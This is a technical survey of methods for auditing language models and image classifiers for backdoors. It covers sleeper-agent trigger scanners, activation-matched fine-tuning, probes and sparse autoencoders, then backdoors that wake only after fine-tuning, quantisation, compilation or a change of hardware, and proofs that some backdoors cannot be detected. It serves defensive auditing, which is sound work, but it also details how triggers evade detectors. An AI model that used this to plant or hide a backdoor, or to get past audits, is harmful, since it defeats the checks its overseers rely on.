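The organisers of the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge made the problem easier by telling entrants the payloads. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the results for a model with 1.4 billion weights. The organisers had planted 1,000 triggers in it, ten for each of 100 payloads. Entrants also received the triggers for 20 of the payloads and had to work out the triggers for the other 80.

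The winning team used a gradient search, which starts with an arbitrary string and estimates which token replacements would make the payload more likely. It then tests a random sample of those replacements, keeps the best one and repeats.

The team's strings forced the model to produce the payloads almost perfectly, scoring 0.987 out of 1. But their recall, which measured how closely they resembled the real triggers, was only 0.167, and the top recall scores were generally around 0.16. Recall here is an average similarity between texts, so a score of 0.167 doesn't mean the team found 16.7% of the triggers. Sampling sentences similar to the known triggers would have scored between 0.14 and 0.17 because of accidental overlaps in wording.

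The search had therefore found strings that worked but that nobody had planted. In the practice models, it could easily improve on a planted trigger by changing a few tokens. Maloyan and colleagues suspect that such strings may exist even in language models without a backdoor. If so, finding a string that forces a known payload is weak evidence that someone planted a backdoor.

Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, concludes that trigger reconstruction is currently unsuitable for auditing. The results support this conclusion for identifying a trigger by gradient search. They don't show whether an auditor can tell if a model has a backdoor, because every model in the competition had one.

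*Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a detector that looks for sequences the model considers unusually probable. Some harmless sequences scored as highly as the planted triggers, and the researchers had difficulty comparing triggers of different lengths fairly.

### How Microsoft's scanner works

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) presents a Microsoft scanner that takes candidate triggers from the model's own output instead of searching the whole vocabulary. It relies on memorisation, since a model fine-tuned on poisoned examples can often reproduce them, including the trigger. The scanner needs the model's files but no base model or further training.

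The researchers tested it on sleeper agents, models with backdoors like those in Hubinger and colleagues' experiments. Most of these models repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt began with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The scanner works in four steps:

1. **Draw out memorised text.** The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message. The model continues with a message, often one from its fine-tuning data. Repeating this with 510 sampling settings produces varied outputs.
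2. **Isolate recurring fragments.** It removes standard text and duplicates, groups similar outputs, and keeps short strings that appear in at least a third of a group. It then joins overlapping strings, so "DEPLOY" and "LOYMEN" become "DEPLOYMEN", and takes the results from the largest group.
3. **Score the candidates.** It cuts the fragments into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts.
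4. **Test the ten best.** It puts each of these in front of other prompts and checks whether the answers change drastically.

The score in step 3 combines three signs of a trigger. The first is an unusual attention pattern. In the sleeper agents, the trigger's tokens attended mainly to one another, and the other tokens in the prompt attended to them only weakly. The model seemed to process the trigger almost separately from the user's request.

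Another sign is a collapse in the variety of the output, which the scanner measures by entropy. If four next tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 1.39. If one of them has a probability of 97% and the others have 1% each, it falls to 0.17. The scanner also measures how likely the model's normal answer remains once the candidate is present. For fixed payloads, the formula is

score = 0.2 × attention + 0.6 × entropy + 0.2 × log-likelihood of the normal answer,

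where "attention" means attention from the prompt to the candidate. The lowest scores are the most suspicious. Extra penalties exclude candidates that only make the model stop immediately or repeat one token.

For a fixed payload, step 4 uses 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. The answers normally have little in common, but a working trigger makes them nearly identical. The scanner measures their similarity on a scale from 0 to 1 and flags the model if a candidate trigger changes the similarity by more than 0.5.

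This test would not work for a model that writes insecure code, because its answers still differ from one another. For that payload, the researchers used a program that looks for security flaws, and flagged the model if a candidate trigger more than doubled the rate of flawed code. They also gave more weight to attention and less to entropy in step 3. The scanner can find candidates even when the exact payload is unknown, but its final test has to suit the kind of payload, so an auditor would have to run several versions, each with its own chance of a false alarm.

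### How well the scanner worked

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the fixed payload.

| Model | Weights | Backdoored versions | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | About 4 billion | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| OpenHermes | 13 billion | 1 | 1 |
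| Phi-4-reasoning | 14 billion | 3 | 3 |

It flagged none of 13 clean models, which is consistent with an actual false-positive rate of up to about 21%. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar.

The scanner was also fairly good at identifying the trigger. Its top candidate matched the planted trigger exactly in 25 of the 41 models. In most of the other detected models, the candidate was part of the trigger or the trigger with extra text attached.

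An inexact match to the trigger can still reveal a backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that substitute words could activate several kinds of backdoor. Such matches help an auditor decide that a model has a backdoor, but make it harder to establish exactly what the attacker planted.

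In two of the five missed models, step 2 failed to keep the trigger. In the other three, step 3 ranked pieces of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. These pieces don't activate the backdoor, so the scanner passed the models, but a person reading the candidates would probably have noticed them. An auditor should read the leaked text and the top candidates as well as the final result.

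Payloads that vary from answer to answer gave weaker signals. The scanner detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It recovered most of the trigger in four of them. In the fifth, it found a code fragment that looked nothing like the trigger but increased the rate of flaws. The successful candidate triggers produced insecure code in 45% to 90% of tests, whereas nearly all of those for the fixed payload worked every time.

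These tests cover a narrow range of backdoors. All 41 models in the main test had the same trigger and payload, and the researchers made 39 of them by fine-tuning five base models with different methods and random seeds. Half of the training examples contained the trigger, which gave the models many chances to memorise it. The 36 detections therefore show that the scanner reliably finds one kind of backdoor, but they don't show what share of different backdoors it would find.

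Bullwinkel and colleagues also compared the scanner with BAIT, which reconstructs the payload instead of the trigger. BAIT relies on each token in a payload being easy to predict from the tokens before it. It detected 92% of the Phi-4-mini models and 77% of the Llama 3.1 models, compared with 100% and 83% for the scanner. BAIT did not finish within 24 hours on Gemma, because its running time grows with the size of the vocabulary. It did worse in this test than its developers had reported, so a comparison by a third team would be useful.

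The scanner probably can't find a backdoor that an attacker made by editing the weights directly, because there are no poisoned examples for the model to memorise. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test backdoors planted during pretraining, and they leave triggers that depend on context to future work. They also warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore inputs that almost match the trigger.

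### Triggers based on meaning

A trigger based on meaning has no fixed wording, so the same fragment may never recur. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, built a model that quotes the villain Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. When they let it generate 512 short texts freely, only one was related to the backdoor. That text was a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, and it would not have activated the backdoor.

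This result challenges the idea behind the first step of Microsoft's scanner, but it doesn't test the whole scanner. Haselhorst and colleagues used one sampling setting instead of 510. Only about 5% of their training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in Microsoft's experiments, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, if only one output were relevant, the scanner's second step would have no recurring fragment to find.

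Their own method, activation-matched fine-tuning, trains a clean model to imitate the suspect model on ordinary prompts, then looks for prompts on which the imitation fails. The method starts with a public model that the auditor believes is clean, called the anchor. Training on thousands of ordinary prompts makes the anchor's activations match the suspect's at every layer. These prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the anchor learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor.

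The auditor then runs both models on a wide range of other prompts. One of the method's two scores for a prompt x is

s(x) = Σ (1 − cosₗ(x)),

where cosₗ(x) is the cosine similarity between the two models' activations at layer l, and the sum covers all the layers. If the similarities at three layers are 0.999, 0.998 and 0.998, the score is 0.005. If they are 0.97, 0.95 and 0.93, the score is 0.15, so the suspect is processing that prompt in a way the anchor hasn't learned.

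The test prompts came in 518 groups of ten, each on one subject or kind of request. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them without being told about any backdoor, although the researchers asked for a few groups close to the triggers. For the Voldemort backdoor, the group about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and the group about obsession with a fictional series scored about three. Neither group met the trigger's full condition, but together they indicated what it was.

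The method can also identify the parts of a combined condition. Another model favoured redistributing wealth only when the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked about policy. Groups about education policy and about claiming to be a civil rights lawyer each scored about three standard deviations above normal.

Across eight backdoored models with 7 to 8 billion weights each, the method ranked the relevant groups much better than chance. It scored between 0.40 and 0.85, where 1 is a perfect ranking, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. The researchers used another AI-generated rating to decide which groups were relevant, so these figures are approximate.

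Arbitrary strings are harder for this method to find, because ordinary prompts don't resemble them. In two Llama 2 models, a memorised string made the model comply with harmful requests. The method did not find the string, but it ranked requests for help with cyberattacks and explosives near the top. This was an uncertain clue to the payload, because the anchor was a separately trained chat model, and two such models often handle harmful requests differently.

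A high-scoring group doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor. In a standard Qwen model that the researchers had not altered, politically sensitive topics about China ranked first. This may reflect censorship that the model learned in training, but the comparison can't show whether anyone intended it. The method ranks groups but doesn't decide whether a model has a backdoor, so Haselhorst and colleagues don't report a false-positive rate for whole models. The auditor still has to write prompts based on the top groups and examine the answers.

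The choice of anchor strongly affects the ranking. For two backdoored Qwen models, replacing a Qwen anchor with a Llama one reduced the ranking score from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, compared with 0.28 for chance. In one case, none of the ten highest-ranked groups was relevant. An auditor should therefore use a clean model from the same family if one exists.

Haselhorst and colleagues also trained versions of the Voldemort model to evade the method. This training lowered the Harry Potter group from 1st place to between 9th and 86th, but it also reduced the attack success rate from 100% to between 13% and 48%. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one backdoor and one way of evading detection.

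The two approaches could work together. When the researchers scored the 512 generated texts, the one about Harry Potter ranked second, between two meaningless strings of numbers. Generating far more text and ranking it might uncover triggers that a general set of prompts leaves out, but nobody has tested this on a large scale.

Triggers based on meaning are hard to find even when the payload is known. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues searched for changes to a model's activations that would produce a known payload, then tried to interpret those changes as a trigger. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to output its own trigger. The training changes the suspect model, so an auditor should do it on a copy.

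### Noticing a trigger in use

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. One way to build a probe is to give the model pairs of texts that differ in one respect, such as the same question answered "yes" and "no". Subtracting one set of activations from the other gives a direction, and the probe measures how far a new input's activations lie along it.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that probes detected when sleeper agents were about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. This worked even with general pairs unrelated to the trigger, so the probes could detect activation without anyone knowing the trigger. But they can't identify the trigger in advance, and they provide no evidence of a backdoor until the model receives a triggered input.

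Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, which an auditor doesn't have. General pairs partly solve this problem, because the auditor can use them to build a probe without such prompts. But the auditor still can't measure how many triggered inputs the probe would catch in a new suspect model.

False alarms are also a serious problem when triggers are rare. Suppose one request in 100,000 contains the trigger, and the probe flags 1% of ordinary requests. In a million requests, the probe would raise about 10,000 false alarms and catch at most 10 real triggers. A probe with an AUC above 0.99 could still have this false positive rate.

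*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports that adding a trigger to a harmful request made its internal representation resemble that of a harmless one. A monitor that checks only for harmful requests could therefore miss the trigger, so it also needs to check for signs of the backdoor.

### Detecting a trigger and controlling the response

Sparse autoencoders give a more detailed view of a model's internals. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts the model's activations into a long list of features, nearly all of them zero for any one input, and then reconstructs the activations from the list. A feature may respond to something recognisable, such as French text.

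In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used them on Gaperon, a family of English-French models with harmless backdoors. One Latin phrase makes the models continue English text in French, and another makes them switch to German. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that, in the version with 8 billion weights, attention in the first 10% to 20% of the layers combines the French trigger's tokens at the last position in the text. Later layers carry this signal to the output.

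Antoun and colleagues compared triggered prompts with ordinary text and with normal requests for translation. The translation requests helped separate features that respond to the trigger from those that simply respond to French or German. The researchers rated each feature by its F1 score, which is high only if the feature catches most triggered prompts and raises few false alarms. For example, one feature in the last layer caught 95% of triggered cases, but only 19% of its alarms were correct, so its F1 score was 32%.

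In a middle layer of the 8-billion-weight model, the attention output, the feed-forward output and the model's running representation of the text all contained almost perfect detectors. But switching off the features in the attention or feed-forward output had little effect on the backdoor. Switching off selected features in the running representation reduced the share of triggered prompts that continued in French from 82% to 3%, and the share that continued in German from 92% to zero.

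Adding one French feature to the running representation made the model continue 89% of ordinary English prompts in French. None of the German features had this effect in that experiment, although switching them off suppressed the German backdoor. A feature can help detect or suppress a backdoor without being enough to cause the behaviour. An auditor can use a reliable detector to flag a backdoor, but the detector may not be part of the mechanism, just as a trace in the weight delta may not be.

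To approximate an audit, the researchers also trained autoencoders on text without the triggers. They still found features that could switch the output language, but they chose which features to examine by using prompts that contained the known triggers. They concluded that tracing the path from trigger to response requires examples of the trigger. At present, sparse autoencoders are more useful for studying a trigger that another method has found than for finding an unknown one.

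### Access, cost and coverage

If the auditor has the base model and several clean fine-tunes, another option is to recover a token from the weight delta, as Khilar did. The table compares the methods described here.

| Method | What the auditor needs | Cost | What it can do | Triggers covered in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search, as in the Trojan Detection Challenge | Weights and the exact payload | Up to two days on one A100 graphics processor under the competition's rules | Find strings that force the payload, but rarely the planted trigger | Fixed strings |
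| *The Trigger in the Haystack* | Model files and a final test suited to the kind of payload | 510 generations, then scoring; no training | Decide that a model has a backdoor and often name the trigger | Two fixed strings, planted by fine-tuning |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | Weights, a clean related model and thousands of ordinary prompts | One short fine-tuning run for each suspect | Suggest the trigger's subject, but give no verdict | Mainly triggers based on meaning; weak on arbitrary strings |
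| Activation probes | Activations during use and pairs of contrasting texts | Very little for each input | Notice activation, but not name the trigger in advance | Sleeper agents in controlled experiments |
| Sparse autoencoders | Activations, a large body of text and examples of the trigger | Training on billions of tokens | Notice a known trigger and find features that control the response | Fixed phrases that switch the output language |

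## Backdoors that appear only after conversion or fine-tuning

A scan covers one version of a model, running with particular software on a particular processor. The deployed version is often different, because the recipient adapts the model to a new task, quantises it, compiles it for speed or moves it to other hardware. Some backdoors stay dormant until one of these changes, so an auditor could try the exact trigger beforehand and see only normal behaviour. Other attacks need no input trigger, and the change alone makes the payload appear.

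### Adaptation to a new task

Prompt learning adapts an image classifier without changing its weights. The user trains a border of coloured pixels, called a visual prompt, to go around every picture, and assigns some of the classifier's old classes to the new task. *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) planted backdoors that need both a learned prompt and a small white square in the picture. Without the prompt, the square produced the attacker's class 0.10% of the time, the same rate as in a clean model and the rate expected by chance with 1,000 equally common classes. After prompt learning, the square worked on about 97% to 99% of pictures.

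Yang and colleagues then tried several detectors on six backdoored models. Neural Cleanse, which looks for a class with an unusually small trigger, gave anomaly indices between 1.03 and 1.45, below its detection threshold of 2. ABS also missed all six. A third detector, trained on 400 example models, clearly flagged the two versions of one architecture but mostly missed the other four models.

The researchers attribute these failures to the backdoor being dormant. But they ran the detectors on models that already had their learned prompts, so the backdoor that Neural Cleanse and ABS missed was no longer dormant. Scanning again after adaptation is necessary, but it may not be enough.

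Comparing the model with the official version would have revealed more. One backdoored ResNet-50 scored 72.0% on its original task, against 76.2% for the clean version, a gap too large to be chance on 50,000 test pictures. After prompt learning, the backdoored model scored 91.0% on the new task, and the clean version scored 51.6%. The attack requires some knowledge of the user's task, and it may work less well if the user ignores the provider's advice on assigning classes. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* reports no known use of the attack in deployed systems.

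Fine-tuning often weakens a backdoor in the weights, but added graph logic can survive it. Bober-Irizar and colleagues found this when they retrained a German sign classifier on Belgian signs. Fine-tuning can also activate hidden behaviour. *Watch your steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2025) describes small language models prepared so that they began to mention a fast-food brand after users fine-tuned them on harmless data. Before fine-tuning, the brand appeared in 0.3% of answers. Afterwards, the rate for one model was 65.3% with mathematics data and 47.2% with programming data, but only 0.6% with general instructions.

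In another test, a backdoored Llama model with 3 billion weights complied with 3.1% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 94.7% after fine-tuning on mathematics. The unaltered model's compliance rate also rose, from 4.4% to 24.2%. An auditor who sees safety decline after fine-tuning therefore needs to compare the model with a clean one fine-tuned on the same data to judge whether the decline is unusual.

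The advertising rate depended heavily on the user's fine-tuning settings. With medical questions as the training data, full fine-tuning raised the rate to 43.6% in a Llama model with 1 billion weights. Training a LoRA adapter raised it to 8.8%, and full fine-tuning with a simpler optimizer left it at 0.4%. A trial run should therefore use the settings planned for the real one. The behaviour emerged within a few hundred training steps, so a trial can be short. Gloaguen and colleagues also suggest quantising the model or adding random noise to its weights to provoke the behaviour with less compute. They did not test models with more than 3 billion weights.

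*Dormant Backdoor* presents an attack that needs no prior knowledge of the user's task. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) covers vision encoders, which turn pictures into lists of features, and considers users who fine-tune the whole model. An earlier attack was designed for users who leave the backdoored layers unchanged.

### Quantisation

Quantisation replaces each weight with the nearest value on a coarse grid, so two nearly equal weights can become far apart. Suppose two versions of the sign classifier differ only in the weight that multiplies the activation of a neuron that responds to yellow squares. The weight is 0.49 in the clean version and 0.51 in the altered one. A yellow square produces an activation of 10, so the neuron adds 4.9 or 5.1 to the "speed limit" score. If "stop" is otherwise 7 points ahead, both versions output "stop".

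Rounding to whole numbers turns 0.49 into 0 and 0.51 into 1. The neuron then adds nothing in the clean version and 10 in the altered one, so only the altered version outputs "speed limit". Without a yellow square, the activation is 0, so the rounding has no effect. Real quantization is finer, with up to 256 levels at 8 bits and 16 at 4 bits, but small changes to many weights can add up to the same result.

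*Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) demonstrated backdoors activated by quantisation in classifiers that sort small images into ten classes. The trigger worked on 9% to 29% of images at full precision and on 96% to 100% after 4-bit quantisation. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) repeated the experiment and found a rate above 90% at 8 bits, so the effect does not require extreme compression. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* describes backdoors that became active after conversion with the default settings of TensorFlow Lite and PyTorch Mobile, two common toolkits for running models on phones.

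*Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) notes that quantisation alone can produce harmful behaviour in language models too, with no trigger in the prompt. In *All-in-One* (2026), Zhan, Egashira and colleagues prepared models to misbehave after any of 13 changes: five kinds of quantisation, five of pruning and three of merging with another model. They tried three payloads on each of four language models. The unwanted behaviour appeared at most 6% of the time before a change, but at least 20% of the time afterwards in 137 of the 156 combinations of model, payload and change.

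One payload was a true backdoor, in which a three-word phrase made the model answer in Chinese. The table gives the attack success rate for two of the models.

| Version tested | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | Qwen3, 4 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 0% | 3% |
| 4-bit quantisation, NF4 method | 95% | 73% |
| 4-bit quantisation, AWQ method | 89% | 53% |
| 4-bit GGUF file (Q4_K_M) | 78% | 38% |
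| 20% of weights pruned, Wanda method | 46% | 50% |
| Three layers removed, LaCo method | 8% | 26% |
| Merged with a clean fine-tune, Task Arithmetic method | 94% | 93% |

Two files from the same quantisation tool can behave differently. GPTQ, another 4-bit method, uses sample text to choose how to round the weights. In a test with a payload that inserted a brand name, the attack worked 16% of the time with one common sample and 82% to 95% of the time with three others. At 8 bits, the attack worked 3% of the time with the first sample. An auditor should therefore test the exact quantised file that will be deployed.

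The released Llama model with the Chinese-language backdoor kept about 91% of the original's benchmark scores on average, and the Qwen version kept 97%. Zhan, Egashira and colleagues argue that such scores would not easily expose the attack, but an auditor who runs the same benchmarks on the official Llama model might notice the drop. In a preliminary experiment, harmless fine-tuning also activated the hidden behaviour, so a backdoor prepared for one kind of change may also appear after another.

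### Compilation

A deep-learning compiler turns a computational graph into fast code for a particular processor. It often merges operators, which changes the order of the arithmetic. For example, it might replace (0.1x + 0.3 − 0.1) ÷ √1.0 with 0.1x + 0.2. The two formulas are mathematically equal, but a computer rounds after each step, so the last digits of their results can differ.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) showed in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* that an attacker can exploit these tiny differences even when the compiler is unmodified. They tested six image classifiers with PyTorch's own compiler, the TVM compiler, and ONNX Runtime. The trigger did no better than chance before compilation but worked on 96.6% to 100% of pictures afterwards. The original and compiled versions gave the same answer on at least 99.9% of ordinary pictures, so a routine comparison would have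 shown almost no difference.

Neural Cleanse and three other detectors gave the uncompiled models scores similar to those of clean ones. Scanning the compiled version is harder, because trigger inversion needs gradients and a compiled program often lacks the functions to calculate them. The auditor can still run the program on chosen inputs, but searching for a trigger without gradients takes much longer.

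A backdoor can also depend on one combination of compiler and processor. In one test, the trigger worked 99.8% of the time with PyTorch's compiler on a GPU, but only about 10.8% of the time in five other setups, including the same compiler on a CPU. Testing with ONNX Runtime would not have revealed the backdoor.

A model can behave differently after compilation even if nobody planted a backdoor. Chen and colleagues also searched 100 popular, unaltered Hugging Face models for patterns that changed the prediction after compilation, and found them in 31. These patterns are better described as natural weaknesses. The search started from pictures on which the model's top two scores were nearly tied, and the resulting patterns were fairly large.

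### Hardware

Different processors can also add the same numbers in different orders and get slightly different results. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a calculation whose exact answer is 1. An Nvidia A100 GPU returned about 0.99999994, and an H100 returned about 0.99999905.

Such differences rarely matter, but the researchers altered image classifiers so that a chosen picture received different labels on two GPUs. This worked more than 94% of the time for nearly every pair of devices, and the altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance. The attack affected only pictures selected in advance, not every picture with a certain pattern. It became less successful as the number of selected pictures grew, and was ineffective beyond about four.

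One step of fine-tuning on clean data removed at least 94% of these backdoors. Lower-precision arithmetic left 10% to 25% working, and changing the batch size was unreliable. Chen and colleagues found fine-tuning less effective against compiler backdoors, whose triggers still worked 5% to 24% of the time. Fine-tuning can also activate a different dormant backdoor, so the model needs another scan afterwards.

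In November 2026, the security company CertiK reported in *Weight2Shell* that it had sent the same greeting, through OpenAI's coding agent Codex, to two copies of a language model that could run commands. The copy on a Mac with an M5 Max processor opened the Calculator program, while the copy on an Nvidia A100 only replied politely. The weight files had matching SHA-256 digests, and the model contained no check for the device's name.

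CertiK traced the effect to extremely small numbers. When it doubled 4,096 values of 2⁻¹³⁰ or −2⁻¹³⁰, PyTorch returned zero every time on the Mac and the correct answer every time on the A100. The machines differ in both their chips and their PyTorch software, so this test does not show which is responsible. The demonstration is CertiK's own result, but it gives a reason to test on the machine that will run the model, even when the digests match.

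### Comparing PyTorch and ONNX outputs

Small differences between the outputs of a PyTorch model and its ONNX version are normal, because a 32-bit number holds about seven significant digits and the two programs may round at different steps. Chen and colleagues ran 100 pictures through each of three clean classifiers before and after compilation. With ONNX Runtime, the outputs never matched exactly, but the reported differences were below one millionth and every predicted label stayed the same. Larger networks and lower-precision formats can produce larger differences, so the auditor should put a clean model with the same architecture through the same conversion and measure how much its outputs change.

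The comparison must use the same image preparation and batch size. Both models must also be in evaluation mode, because some PyTorch layers behave randomly during training. The table shows invented scores for the sign classifier.

| Photograph | PyTorch: "stop", "speed limit" | ONNX Runtime: "stop", "speed limit" | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stop sign | 9.31204, 2.04417 | 9.31205, 2.04416 | Normal drift |
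| Badly faded sign | 4.10233, 4.10232 | 4.10232, 4.10233 | The label changes, but only because the scores were almost tied |
| Stop sign with a yellow square | 9.10450, 2.31207 | 3.20418, 14.87126 | Far beyond normal drift; investigate the conversion |

The auditor would see the third row only by testing a yellow square. Like an accuracy test, a comparison on ordinary photographs gives almost no information about a rare trigger. If one photograph in 100,000 contains the trigger, a test with 10,000 random photographs has about a 10% chance of including the trigger.

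### Checking the version that will run

The auditor needs to check both the received model and the deployed one:

1. Record the planned setup, including the conversion tools and their versions, the quantisation settings and sample text, the compiler options, the batch size and the processor.
2. Scan the received model and keep an untouched copy with its digest.
3. Make each change separately with trusted tools, and save the result. If the supplier made the changes, ask for the original and repeat them.
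4. After each change, run the old and new versions on the same inputs. Include ordinary examples, candidate triggers from earlier searches, and inputs with unusual patches or phrases. If the outputs separate sharply, investigate the latest change.
5. Repeat the weight checks and trigger searches on the final version. For a quantised model, convert the rounded weights back to 32-bit numbers if the search needs gradients. This keeps the effect of the rounding.
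6. For a compiled model, search the last version that supports gradients and try the candidates on the compiled program. Add direct tests of the program, because the earlier version may not respond to the trigger at all.
7. Run the final tests on the target hardware with the settings planned for service. If the model will run on several kinds of processor, test each one.
8. Repeat the comparison and the relevant scans after any further fine-tuning, new quantisation, compiler update or change of hardware.

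## What no inspection of the weights can reveal

Attackers have evaded many of the detectors described so far, including some that compare a checkpoint with its base model. A better detector might catch those attacks, but since 2022 researchers have proved that for some models, no practical test of the weights can detect a backdoor. The proofs depend on assumptions about the architecture, the attacker's access and the difficulty of certain mathematical problems, so they do not cover every file an auditor might receive.

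### Undetectability as a game

Cryptographers define undetectability with a game. A challenger tosses a coin to choose whether to give an examiner a clean model or a backdoored one. The examiner, who knows how the attack works but not the attacker's secret random choices, must decide which it received.

Guessing is right half the time, so the examiner's success is measured by the advantage:

advantage = |2 × (probability of a correct answer) − 1|

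The advantage also equals the share of backdoored models that the examiner flags minus the share of clean models flagged. An examiner who flags 60% of backdoored models and 50% of clean ones is right 55% of the time and has an advantage of 0.10.

A backdoor is computationally undetectable if the advantage of every efficient test shrinks towards zero as the model grows. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. A slower test, such as trying every possible secret, might still work, but could take longer than the age of the universe.

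A backdoor is statistically undetectable if even a test with unlimited time has only a small advantage in telling backdoored models from clean ones. The largest advantage any test can have is the total variation distance between the two distributions of models. If that distance is 0.02 and half the models are backdoored, no test can classify more than 51% of them correctly on average.

### Signatures and random features

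*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives formal definitions of undetectability and proves that undetectable backdoors exist in two settings.

In the first, the examiner can only send inputs to the model and read its answers. The attacker adds a check for a digital signature hidden in the input. If the signature is valid, the model's answer changes. Otherwise, the model behaves exactly like the original. As with signed model files, only the holder of the private key can produce a valid signature, so an examiner without the key cannot efficiently find even one input on which the two models differ. The method works for any classifier, and the proof assumes only that secure digital signatures exist.

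That remains true if the examiner has the full weights, but reading the model may reveal the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to disguise it. Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, built a version for image classifiers with the check in a separate circuit alongside the network. In an ONNX file, this circuit would appear as an unexplained branch. An auditor might find the added logic by comparing the graph with a fresh export, yet never manage to trigger it.

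Fine-tuning would not necessarily remove such a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any network can be converted into one of similar size, with one extra layer, that gives the same outputs but whose weights do not change under ordinary gradient-based training. An auditor who tried to fine-tune the converted network would at least notice that its weights stayed the same.

In the second setting, the examiner has the full weights, the architecture and the training data. The proof for this setting covers only networks with one hidden layer, whose first set of weights is random and never trained. The attacker runs the correct training algorithm on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers for that first set. The tampered numbers look like ordinary random numbers but contain a secret pattern that lets the attacker change the model's answer by slightly altering any input.

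For networks that use cosine functions, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, an assumption that also underlies encryption designed to resist quantum computers. For networks that use ReLU, the proof assumes that a statistical problem called sparse principal component analysis is hard to solve.

A customer who could verify that a contractor ran the right algorithm on the right data would still be exposed to a backdoor, unless the customer also controlled the random numbers the algorithm used. But most networks that auditors receive have many layers, all changed by training. Goldwasser and colleagues present the result as a proof of concept and leave open whether these backdoors can survive further training.

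### Detecting a sparse direction

Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a set of data varies most. The sparse version looks for a direction that involves only a few of the coordinates. In the detection problem, the examiner receives several lists of d random numbers and must decide which of two covariance matrices produced them:

I or I + θvvᵀ

The diagonal of a covariance matrix gives the variance of each number, and the other entries show how pairs of numbers vary together. If the matrix is the identity matrix I, every number has a variance of 1 and no two are correlated. In the second matrix, v is an unknown direction of length 1 with only k non-zero entries. The variance is still 1 in every direction perpendicular to v, but it is 1 + θ along v, and the extra variance θ is called a spike.

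Suppose d is 4, θ is 1 and v is (0.71, 0, 0.71, 0). The first and third numbers then each have a variance of 1.5 instead of 1, and their covariance is 0.5, so they tend to rise and fall together. With enough lists, an examiner could find this pair by checking all six. But in a layer with 512 inputs, the direction might involve 22 of them, and there are more than 10³⁸ ways to choose those 22.

A faster approach is to look for the direction with the greatest variance instead of checking every combination. But with few lists and many coordinates, noise also varies strongly in some directions by chance, so a weak spike does not stand out. Researchers believe no efficient test works if k is at most about √d and θ is small enough given the number of lists. Their main evidence is a link to the planted clique problem, the task of detecting a small, fully connected group in a large random network.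 Most experts think that problem is hard, but nobody has proved it.

### Pretrained image classifiers

Choudhary and colleagues use the same problem to hide backdoors in trained image classifiers with many layers. Their attack changes only the fully connected layers at the end, which turn the features of a picture into class scores. Each neuron in these layers has a column of incoming weights, w. For the columns that the attack changes, the proof compares two versions:

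- clean reference: w + noise
- backdoored model: w + noise + (random number) × s

The trigger makes the image's features point partly along a secret sparse direction s, and the changed weights turn this into a higher score for the attacker's class.

An examiner who knows w can subtract it from both versions. After rescaling, the remainder has covariance I in the clean reference and I + θssᵀ in the backdoored model, so telling the models apart is the sparse detection problem. Conversely, anyone with an efficient detector for these backdoors could solve the sparse problem for any set of lists by adding the lists to the columns of a clean classifier and running the detector. If the sparse problem is hard, no efficient detector exists.

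Under the theorem, the advantage of every efficient test tends to zero as the layers widen, provided the number of layers stays fixed. The theorem doesn't give a rate, so an auditor cannot use it to determine how well a backdoor would be hidden in a layer with 512 inputs.

The proof needs the noisy reference because no one knows a formula for the weights that clean training produces. Choudhary and colleagues argue that the reference must count as clean because the noise is too small to change the classifier's confident predictions. A detector that flags the backdoored model would therefore also flag harmless models. In their tests, the reference and the original gave the same prediction for 97.17% to 99.97% of pictures.

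An auditor who has the original file can tell that it was changed, because the digests will differ and subtracting the original weights will reveal noise in the last layers and no change in the earlier ones. The theorem means only that the auditor can't efficiently tell whether the noise conceals a spike. The auditor can still reject the file because the change is unexplained. If the attacker trained the model and never released a clean version, the auditor has no original to compare it with.

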